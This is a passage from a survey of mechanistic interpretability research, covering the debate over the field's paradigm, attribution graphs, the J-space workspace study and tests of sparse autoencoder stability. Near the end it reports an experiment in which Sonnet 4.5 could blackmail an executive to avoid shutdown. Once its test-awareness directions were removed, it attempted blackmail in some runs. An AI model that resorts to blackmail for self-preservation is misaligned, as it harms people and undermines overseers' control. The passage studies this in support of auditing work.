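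By Kuhn's test, mechanistic interpretability was a separate community. It did not train newcomers as neuroscientists, and few neuroscientists joined, which surprised Sharkey because the methods are so similar. It was also not part of academic machine learning, at least at first. Whether it had a paradigm depends on the work its members learned to imitate, much of which came from Anthropic, and only indirectly on neuroscientists' discoveries decades earlier.

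### How much really came from neuroscience

A reader with a background in neuroscience made the sharpest comments on Sharkey's history, noting that the shared ideas date from roughly the 1960s to the 1990s, when neuroscience, psychology and AI were much less separate than they are now. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, briefly worked in a psychology department, and many leading figures of the time thought of themselves as cognitive scientists, so it is a stretch to credit their ideas to neuroscience.

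The commenter also saw some merit in Sharkey's view, because computer scientists mostly set these ideas aside until recently while neuroscientists kept thinking about them. But it is unclear how many of the advances computational neuroscientists made between 1990 and 2020 reached interpretability.

This objection is mostly about names. Sharkey's parent discipline explicitly includes connectionism, which was part of cognitive science, so he could call the parent discipline something else and keep his argument. The question about the decades after 1990 matters more, because a community that stopped learning from its parent discipline is a poor example of one working under that discipline's paradigm.

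The same commenter thought that some of the shared methods prove very little about a link to neuroscience. Turning something up or down to see what happens is the most basic kind of experiment, and nearly every science uses it. Interpretability researchers would surely have come up with ablation even if computational neuroscience had never existed. Most sciences also try to break functions down into more precise parts, so the fact that both fields reward this work does not show a special link between them. Computational neuroscience is the best candidate if the paradigm must come from an existing field other than machine learning, but the commenter called this a low bar.

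A shared method is stronger evidence that one field inherited it from the other when the two were unlikely to invent it independently. Sparse coding is better evidence by this standard than ablation, because it is a specific technique that neuroscientists developed for their own problems and that interpretability researchers made central to their work. The commenter found another plausible example in both fields' practice of reducing activity to a few dimensions and looking for cycles in it.

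Sharkey softened his position somewhat in a reply to another commenter, Adam Shai. He said that the boundary around mechanistic interpretability is fairly arbitrary, and that the field has largely overtaken computational neuroscience as a source of interesting ideas.

### The research missing from the story

Another commenter asked why Sharkey's history leaves out explainable AI, the wider body of research on explaining machine-learning systems. According to this commenter, Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distance his work from methods with known weaknesses, and mechanistic methods then failed in the same ways. The commenter was therefore not surprised by the disappointing results with SAEs, and thought the interesting question was why the community took so long to discuss them.

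Saphra and Wiegreffe confirm part of this. Olah has said more than once that he chose the term to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which researchers increasingly distrusted by 2020. His programme was new in computer vision, where saliency dominated. But when the community moved to language models, it entered a field whose researchers had looked inside networks since at least 2016 and had held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. They had already studied individual neurons, looked for linguistic structure in activations, and tested some of their findings by intervening on the network.

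A popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, and classified the technique as mechanistic but the paper as non-mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the technique's use on neural networks to two papers from 2020.

The neglected literature contained warnings as well as methods. Many early researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. Critics then found that without proper controls, a probe often seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. A probe can also detect a property that the network never uses. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that many of these criticisms also apply to SAEs, including the lack of causal grounding.

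Some philosophers defend the separation of the two fields. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that recent work in explainable AI divides a system into pieces and fails to show how the whole works, which people need to know for safety. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by its goal, which includes producing falsifiable explanations that trace the causal process from end to end. This definition is clear, but it may exclude much of the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that if an explanation must cover the whole path from input to output, most early mechanistic work does not qualify. Induction heads, for example, are attention heads that help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and looking at what followed it. Even this celebrated finding falls short, because it explains only one step on the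 path.

Sharkey does not directly answer the charge of neglect in his post. He comes closest when he acknowledges, as he repeats to Shai, that many researchers see the field as a branch of interpretability or machine learning and may reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic. The charge weakens his account of the second wave, because an anomaly is supposed to violate expectations, and researchers who knew the literature on probes had reason to expect some of these problems.

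### A word for a field without a good paradigm

A commenter called TsviBT accepted Sharkey's point for the sake of argument and asked what people should say instead of "pre-paradigmatic" when they mean that a field has "no remotely satisfactory paradigm" for working on the parts that really matter.

Daniel Tan proposed simply saying that mech interp lacks good paradigms, as he had already argued in his post *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms* (2024). The objection was that an adjective, unlike a sentence, marks out a category, which might also include AI alignment, and lets people discuss what such fields have in common and how to do research in them. It remained open whether there is such a category, and whether it would include every area without a good paradigm or only those where a good one could exist and its absence ought to change how people work.

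TsviBT's usage departs from Kuhn, who thought a paradigm could leave important facts unexplained. But it is reasonable to want a word for what TsviBT describes. The usage also explains why some readers were unmoved when Sharkey showed that a framework exists, since they had been complaining that it does not work.

### What turns on the label

Shai asked whether the label should change what an ordinary researcher does. He guessed that most people who call the field pre-paradigmatic mean that it has no good paradigm yet, and wondered whether the dispute was only about words. Sharkey was not sure that the label affects anyone's actions. He might once have told interpretability researchers to read more computational neuroscience, but he doubted that this would have saved them a huge amount of time.

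The dispute over whether the field has a paradigm is therefore verbal. Sharkey, Shai, TsviBT and Tan all think the present framework falls short, but they disagree about whether to call a poor paradigm a paradigm. Whether the parent discipline is called "neuroscience" or "cognitive science" matters just as little.

Shai and Sharkey disagree about how far a better framework is from current ideas. Both think that neuroscience may lack the right one. Shai saw weak evidence for this in the limited progress that the approach borrowed from neuroscience has made on artificial networks, even though experiments on them are easy. Sharkey expected the right framework to be closer to current ideas than Shai did, and argued that slow progress in neuroscience is not evidence of how far away it is. If Sharkey is right, researchers should repair sparse decomposition or replace one of its assumptions, but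 if Shai is right, they may need to start from different concepts.

Whether the seven anomalies amount to a crisis is also a substantive question. Ordinary research resolved one of them, shrinkage, and may resolve the others. Whether researchers expect it to will determine if they try to build a better SAE or look for a different basic unit.

The argument over how to define a feature is about more than words. Kuhn observed that scientists could not accept Ohm's law, which relates current, voltage and resistance, without redefining "current" and "resistance". The law met strenuous opposition because it would have been false under the old meanings. Kuhn suspected that every revolution involves giving up some statements that had partly served as definitions. "Features are the basic units of neural networks" may be such a statement, since researchers have used it both to describe networks and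 to define "feature".

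## The view that sparse decomposition is the right core and needs additions

Anthropic's interpretability team has kept the working hypothesis that features are the basic units. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares features to the cells of an organism, but admits that cells are well defined and its own notion of a feature is still fuzzy. It also calls interpretability pre-paradigmatic. It argues for continuing with sparse features because the method already finds mechanisms in a commercial language model, experiments on the model can confirm them, and the method's failures are specific enough to work on.

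Olah had argued similarly in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). A year earlier he would have named superposition as the field's most important problem. Researchers had since made a lot of progress on it with sparse autoencoders, and he thought that none of the remaining problems blocked the others as superposition had, so researchers could work on them in parallel.

### From a list of features to a graph

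An SAE shows which latents are active at one layer, but not how they produce the latents at the next. In a transformer, each token has a running vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Some layers consist of attention heads, and the others, called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), process each token separately with ordinary neurons. Because those neurons are nonlinear, the effect of one latent on a later one depends on what else passes through the MLP at the same time.

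Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, deal with this by replacing the MLPs. They train a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents (which they call features) each read the residual stream at one layer and help to rebuild the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer ℓ:

Latents: a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

Rebuilt MLP output: ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream, and JumpReLU is a variant of ReLU that also sets small positive values to zero. The training loss is the same kind as an SAE's, summed over all layers. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, has 30 million latents.

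Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". The best replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. That is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt. They copy the attention patterns (how much each token draws on every other) and the normalisation factors from the original run and hold them constant. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder got an MLP output wrong. These error terms guarantee that the corrected version reproduces the original output exactly, so the match is not evidence that the latents are right.

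They gain linearity, since a latent's input, before the threshold, is now a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of source s to target t is a_s × w_st, where a_s is the activation of s and the weight w_st is the sum over all direct routes from s to t. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" latent has activation 2 and a weight of 0.4 to a "say Austin" latent, and a "capital" latent has activation 1.5 and a weight of 0.6 to the same target. They contribute 0.8 and 0.9. If an error term contributes −0.2, the total input to "say Austin" is 1.5.

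An attribution graph is a diagram of these sums. Its nodes are the active latents, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs, and its edges are the contributions. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then manually group latents that play the same role into "supernodes".

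### How Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The attribution graph indicated that Haiku partly relies on a memorised connection between Dallas and Austin, and partly works out first that the state is Texas. When it does the latter, "Dallas" latents activate "Texas" latents, which combine with "capital" latents to promote "Austin".

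The graph describes the replacement model, so they tested whether it also held for Haiku. They inhibited one group of latents at a time in Haiku by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value.

| Intervention | Result in Haiku |
|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
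| Inhibit "say a capital" | The model gives completions that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

They took the "California" latents from a run of the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The swap is the best evidence of the four. Inhibiting almost anything might spoil an answer, but damage alone would be unlikely to produce the capital of California. The researchers also settled on their labels and groups before seeing the intervention results.

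Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is guaranteed by the method. The intervention holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so effects on latents before that layer have to match the graph's direct effects. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's output. In a broader test on pairs of latents, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence predicted from their graphs and the measured effect of an ablation. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after an intervention but much worse many layers later.

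Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify precisely. The published cases are successes, and even those cover only a small fraction of what the model does. But the method has spread beyond its inventors. Anthropic released a version that runs on open models, and Neuronpedia, a platform for sharing interpretability results, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

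### Missing features, or dark matter

Eight months before the papers on attribution graphs, Olah listed "the next five hurdles" for the field: missing features, features spread across layers, attention, interference between weights, and zooming out to larger structure.

He illustrated the first with San Francisco. His team had trained an SAE that found 13 million features, including some for the city's neighbourhoods. But Claude can also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections, and each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such places. Olah inferred that the model has at least a hundred times more features than the SAE had found, most of them very rare. He called them the dark matter of neural networks and thought that researchers might never be able to observe features below some level of rarity. His estimate is based on what the model can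 do and assumes that each piece of knowledge has its own feature.

Ameisen and colleagues use "dark matter" more broadly, for any part of the model's mechanisms that their transcoder leaves out. Reconstruction error measures this roughly. Their largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalised error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 latents active per token. For the 18-layer model, the figures were 11.5% and 88.

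In a graph, the missing part appears as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a trace stops when it reaches one. In a representative graph, 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back through latents to the words of the prompt. Tracing works much less well on other prompts. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers therefore could not find out what had triggered the refusal, which a safety researcher would want to know.

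A larger dictionary reduces the error, with diminishing returns, but also causes feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent active on all of them. They found none, and the latents became less general as the transcoder grew. They suggest hierarchical dictionaries, such as "Matryoshka" SAEs, in which general and specific latents can coexist.

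Some of the error may also not come from missing features. A large enough dictionary would eventually capture any remaining rare features, though perhaps only with an impractical amount of compute, but no dictionary would capture error that isn't made of sparse directions. Error that shrinks slowly as the dictionary grows is compatible with both explanations.

### Features spread across layers

Networks often amplify the same feature over several layers, so training a separate transcoder for each layer produces a chain of near-copies. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built this way contained a seven-step path of only Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder, which was designed to avoid this repetition, reduced them all to latents in the first layer. In a comparison of the two methods, the average path from prompt to answer was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders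 and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder. Shorter paths leave fewer places where a single missing latent can break the trace.

But the chain may have been real. In the graph with separate transcoders, the Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the two kinds then reinforced each other through the following layers. The simpler cross-layer graph cannot show these interactions. If the original model does work that way, that graph is wrong about the mechanism even though it predicts the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues call this problem mechanistic unfaithfulness and note that even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data could have it.

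### Attention

Attribution graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they record what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved. For example, a model continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An induction head finds the word that followed the earlier "Aunt" and copies it. The graph for Haiku only shows that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. Since older methods could explain this copying in small models, Ameisen and colleagues admit that one might see their graph as a regression. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) likewise criticizes feature circuits in general for treating attention as a constant.

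The same gap affects more interesting behaviour. Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945, as the year World War II ended. Its graph traced the answer to a latent that was active on the correct option, but did not show how the model had recognised that option as correct.

Explaining attention in terms of features requires pairs of them. Before normalisation, the strength with which a head at token q draws on token k is x_qᵀ M x_k, where the head's weights determine the matrix M. If each residual stream is a sum of features, x_q = Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ and x_k = Σⱼ bⱼeⱼ, then the score is

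Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (dᵢᵀ M eⱼ)

with one term for each pair. In the example with Aunt Sally, one would expect a large term for the pair "this word is Aunt" and "the word before this one was Aunt". The trouble is the number of terms. With 100 active latents at each token there are 10,000 pairs for every two tokens, and a model has many heads.

Studying attention heads one at a time may also be misleading. Anthropic built a toy model that had to imitate five attention operations with fewer than five heads, and the result strongly resembled the geometry of superposition. Real models may also spread one operation over several heads. In response, Anthropic tried multitoken transcoders, in which each latent has its own mixture of the heads' attention patterns.

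*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns in terms of interacting features and adds these explanations to attribution graphs, which lacked them in March 2025. But Anthropic researchers were still building basic tools for looking at attention heads in 2026, such as the viewer in *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026). *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, from the same year, begins by observing that researchers lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token. It looks for small subspaces in which queries and keys align, and reports finding interpretable ones in language models.

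### Interference between weights

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt. To find out what a model does in general, researchers want to know the fixed strength of the connection between any two latents. A cross-layer transcoder provides this strength as a virtual weight, which is the dot product of what the source latent writes to the layers in between and the direction that the target latent reads.

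Superposition makes these weights hard to use. Most latents' directions aren't quite perpendicular, so nearly every latent has some connection to every other, even when the two are never active together and so never affect each other. Ameisen and colleagues examined a latent that promotes the names of games and found that many of its strongest connections had no clear relation to games.

Their main remedy is to multiply each virtual weight V by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

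V × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

If V is 5 but the two latents never occur together, the result is zero and the spurious connection disappears. If V is only 0.1 but the source averages 20 when the target is active, the result is 2. For the latent about games, this adjustment brought many more sensible connections to the top of the ranking. But the second example shows a weakness, since the ranking now depends heavily on which latents tend to occur together and much less on the weights.

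Inhibition is a worse problem. If one latent reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so the formula gives zero for an important connection. In Haiku, for example, "can't answer" latents are active by default and latents for familiar names suppress them, which helps to explain why the model sometimes makes things up. Comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin revealed this suppression. An ordinary attribution graph would have missed it because such graphs contain only active latents.

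Restricting the subject matter works better. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, most of the connections between latents were interpretable. A latent for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" feeds latents for sums that end in 5. When the researchers suppressed the latents for the final 6 in 36 + 59, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for the final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. The researchers had also mislabelled some arithmetic latents at first, after reading only the texts that activated them. They could check those latents on every possible sum, but nobody has a comparable complete set of inputs for checking latents for refusals or flattery.

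### Zooming out, and a possible workspace

Even after pruning, an attribution graph can contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Grouping related latents into supernodes makes the graph readable, but Ameisen and colleagues, who looked for larger structure one prompt at a time, found no automatic grouping method that was good enough for all their cases.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, propose a structure that holds across prompts. They take the idea from global workspace theory, which says that most of the brain's processing happens in specialised systems outside awareness, while a small amount of information becomes available to many of those systems at once. Gurnee and colleagues ask whether some of a language model's representations play a similar functional role, and take no position on whether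 the model has experiences.

To find candidates, they measure how much a small change to the residual stream at one layer would affect the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They average this over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns the final layer into scores for words gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The direction for "spider", for instance, makes the model more likely on average to write "spider" now or later. The averaging is meant to remove effects peculiar to one context. This method is called the Jacobian lens. The paper uses the term J-space for the set of activations that a few of these directions can build, usually at most 25. The J-space is a sparse decomposition, but its dictionary comes from the model's effect on words, so every entry has a label from the start.

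Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed to 6. On 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the directions for the answers themselves worked only later in the network. This suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer, and that the spider swap doesn't work just because the spider direction contains some of "8".

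Gurnee and colleagues chose these directions for their effect on the output. To test whether the J-space matters more than other representations of the same concept, they derived a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder outside it. The part inside accounted for about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, which fell to 6% when they prevented the remainder from acting through the J-space.

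Other tests were designed to find tasks that don't need the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage, Sonnet normally names García Márquez. When "Spanish" was replaced with "French" in the J-space, it named Victor Hugo but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at every token, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but barely affected multiple-choice tests and sentiment classification.

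A workspace should also make one representation available to many processes. Swapping "France" for "China" correctly changed the capital, language and continent in the model's answers. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right answer only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Swaps worked particularly badly for numbers. The weights provide better evidence. MLPs in the middle layers amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and a small set of attention heads carries J-space content from token to token. With those heads disabled, the rate at which the model could report a concept planted in its activations fell from 54% to 9%.

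These results make the J-space a serious candidate for larger structure, probably the best so far. It reduces a model's state to a few dozen words and picks out representations that matter for reasoning. But it explains at most a tenth of the variance in the activations, and the paper offers no evidence that the remaining processing divides into separate modules, as the theory says it does in the brain. The lens only covers concepts that are a single token long, and it finds almost nothing in the first third of the network, which may be a limitation of the lens. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic during the study, and the study changed partly in response (Dehaene and Naccache 2026, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*). Their commentary is therefore closer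 to peer review than to an independent replication.

### How much has to be a feature

The weak feature hypothesis is that some of the things a network represents correspond to directions in its activations. The strong feature hypothesis is that a network consists entirely of such features, so a complete list of them and their interactions would fully explain it.

The experiments with Texas and spiders are good evidence for the weak hypothesis but provide very little evidence about the strong one. Being able to draw an attribution graph for any prompt doesn't support the strong hypothesis either, because the error nodes and fixed attention patterns absorb whatever the latents fail to explain, so researchers could draw such a graph even for a network in which hardly anything was a feature.

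A network can also follow a rule without representing it. An induction head doesn't need a direction that stands for the rule "copy what came next", because the rule is in the weights it uses to match tokens. Similarly, a model might tend to agree with its users without an "agree with the user" feature causing it to. A researcher who looked only for active features could miss this tendency even after finding every feature.

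Defenders of sparse decomposition can fairly reply that they never meant to study features alone. Circuits have included weights since 2020, and Kamath and colleagues describe the matching itself in terms of features. But then the explanation depends on the connections between features, and interference makes those connections difficult to read.

There may also be more than one good way to divide up a computation. The transcoder found latents for rough sizes and final digits, while concurrent work by Kantamneni and Tegmark described addition through periodic representations of numbers. Ameisen and colleagues see the two accounts as largely compatible, and grant that their latents may not be the most economical description. The weak hypothesis easily accommodates the possibility of several good decompositions, which is more awkward for the view that the network consists of one particular set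 of features.

Olah's position is somewhere between the two hypotheses. In the 2024 update he separated the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly. Features behave linearly if they combine by addition and if scaling one changes its intensity but not its meaning. He was willing to give up one-dimensionality, since most existing work could adapt to multidimensional features, including the curved ones that some researchers now favour. If features did not behave linearly, he wrote, it would be "back to the drawing board", because researchers would have to reconsider even how to think about weights.

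Linearity is enough to trace a mechanism that researchers have found, but not to rule one out. Gurnee and colleagues put Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The model attempted no blackmail in 180 runs, and it often remarked that the scenario was a test. When they removed a few dozen directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the remarks fell from 71% of runs to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Removing those directions was enough to show that recognising the test had helped to restrain the model.

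However, if an auditor finds no sign of blackmail in the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues warn against concluding that the model isn't considering it, because a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the J-space. To draw that conclusion from a list of features, the auditor would need something close to the strong hypothesis to hold, and a dictionary that leaves very little unexplained.

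## Whether sparse autoencoders find units that belong to the model

An SAE's latents depend partly on the model and partly on the SAE, including its size, its sparsity penalty and the random weights it starts from. If the latents are units of the model, SAEs that differ in these ways should find the same ones, and an SAE should not find equally convincing latents in an untrained network. Researchers have tested both predictions and have also trained SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew.

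### A different random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same activations from Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and saw the data in the same order; only the random seed that sets the starting weights differed. Since latents have no fixed order, an algorithm paired each latent in one SAE with one in the other, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, to maximize the average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the latents met this standard. For Llama 3 8B, a model 50 times larger, with 131,000 latents per SAE, 30% did.

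After seven more SAEs were trained on Pythia, on average about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no partner in any of the other eight. Many of these latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.87 out of 1 on an automated test. The latent paired with it in the second SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who trains a single SAE will therefore probably miss interpretable latents that another run would have found.

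Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active latents per token reduced it. ReLU SAEs with the usual sparsity penalty agreed with one another more than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs had found overlaps above 90%. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss having many local minima, so different starting weights lead to different solutions. They also learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its widely used public collection, so agreement between those SAEs is weaker evidence than it seems.

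### Directions that vary within a subspace that recurs

The pairing test cannot distinguish a direction that has disappeared from one that has rotated. If a model's activations are spread evenly around the plane, one SAE might learn the three arrows 120 degrees apart, and a second might learn three arrows halfway between them. Each of the second SAE's arrows would have a similarity of only 0.5 with the nearest original arrow, so none would count as shared, even though the two SAEs describe the plane equally well.

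Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence of something similar in a real model in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other SAEs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

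The directions of the unstable latents spanned about 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. The main directions of the unstable group in one SAE also approximated the unstable groups in the others well. Some of this overlap would occur by chance, because 60% of a layer is a large region. But a simple classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked about as well on another, which suggests that the unstable latents in different runs cover the same region but divide it up differently.

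To test whether this alone could produce instability, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They acknowledge that this does not prove every unstable latent in a language model arises this way. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) predicts a similar pattern from the mathematics of autoencoders, in which the starting weights affect individual directions within a subspace more than the subspace itself.

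Unstable latents also matter less to the model's output. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents fire less often, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents often mention word fragments, while stable ones more often track phrases and broader meanings. The instability that Paulo and Belrose found is real but seems concentrated in the less important part of the dictionary. Where only the subspace recurs, a single direction may be the wrong kind of unit, as argued by researchers who favour geometric units such as manifolds.

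### A different dictionary size

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) examines whether an SAE of any size finds canonical units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and atomic. It tests completeness by "stitching", or inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Reconstruction improves if the added latents carry information the smaller SAE was missing, and gets worse if they duplicate information it already had.

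They applied this to eight SAEs for GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 that did not closely match any in the SAE with 768. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's average squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other text, while the larger SAE's error rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. Smaller SAEs therefore leave out some features altogether.

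Larger dictionaries can learn latents for combinations of features, because the sparsity penalty rewards them. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, six latents are enough, but an SAE with nine can learn one for each combination, such as a blue square, without representing anything new.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

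The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so a latent may be more than the sum of the parts the meta-SAE found. The meta-SAE is also an SAE, with the same bias toward sparse sums, so its parts aren't necessarily more basic. They did resemble the latents of small SAEs trained directly on GPT-2, but the same method produced both. Leask and colleagues studied only two models and no very large SAEs, and they were unsure whether canonical units exist. Their experiments do show that the units depend partly on the SAE size the researcher chooses.

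### Why the latent for S ignores "short"

Feature absorption is a clearer example of structure that comes from the method, because it follows from the loss. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it in *A is for Absorption* by looking for latents that represent a word's first letter, a task for which they knew every correct answer. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, latent 6510 fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "SHORT", fires on that word instead.

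They used a linear probe to find the model's direction for "starts with S". The "short" latent's direction had a similarity of 0.12 with that direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But on "short" this latent was about five times as active as the main latent usually is, so it added roughly the same amount of the S direction. Ablating it strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but the ablation had no significant effect when they first removed the S component from the latent's direction.

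A small calculation shows why training produces this. Let s and w be perpendicular vectors of length one, where s is the direction for "starts with S" and w is the direction for the rest of what the model represents about "short". The activation for "short" is then s + w.

| Dictionary | Code for "short" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| s and w | Both latents at 1 | 2λ |
| s and (s + w)/√2 | Second latent only, at 1.41 | 1.41λ |

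Both dictionaries rebuild "short" exactly, and both handle other S-words with the first latent, so the second dictionary has the lower loss. The second dictionary works only because "short" always starts with S. If w sometimes occurred without s, its second latent would wrongly add s.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only with another, the SAE absorbed the more general feature into the latent for the more specific one. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting.

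To measure absorption in language models, they started from the words whose first letter the probe identifies correctly. They counted a word as absorbed if all the usual latents for its letter were silent, and the latent with by far the largest effect on the answer contained some of the probe's direction. The absorption rate is

absorbed words / words the probe identifies correctly

Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because the metric leaves out cases in which several latents share the absorbed letter or the main latent fires weakly. The metric also cannot be used after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to another token.

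Feature splitting can be less harmful than absorption. One SAE had separate latents for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L", and a researcher can find both and use them together. Chanin and colleagues counted a split when adding another latent to a simple classifier improved its score by more than 0.03. An absorbed letter is harder to deal with because it is scattered over latents for individual words.

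Absorption also makes stability across seeds weaker evidence that a latent belongs to the model. Absorption lowers the loss, so training favors it whatever the seed. A latent could therefore recur in every run even if the sparsity penalty caused its odd exceptions.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes after replacing the models' weights with random ones. In many settings, the latents' interpretability scores and the SAEs' reconstruction quality were similar to those for trained models. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so an SAE can learn a latent for a particular word. An accurate description of that latent doesn't show that the network learned a computation. The paper recommends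 that researchers routinely compare their results with those from a random network.

Stability distinguishes trained models from randomly initialised ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents collapsed, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one baseline they froze the decoder directions at random values, and in another they froze the encoder's. A third let the decoder directions move during training, but only while each kept a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. They report these scores:

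| Test | Random baselines | Trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
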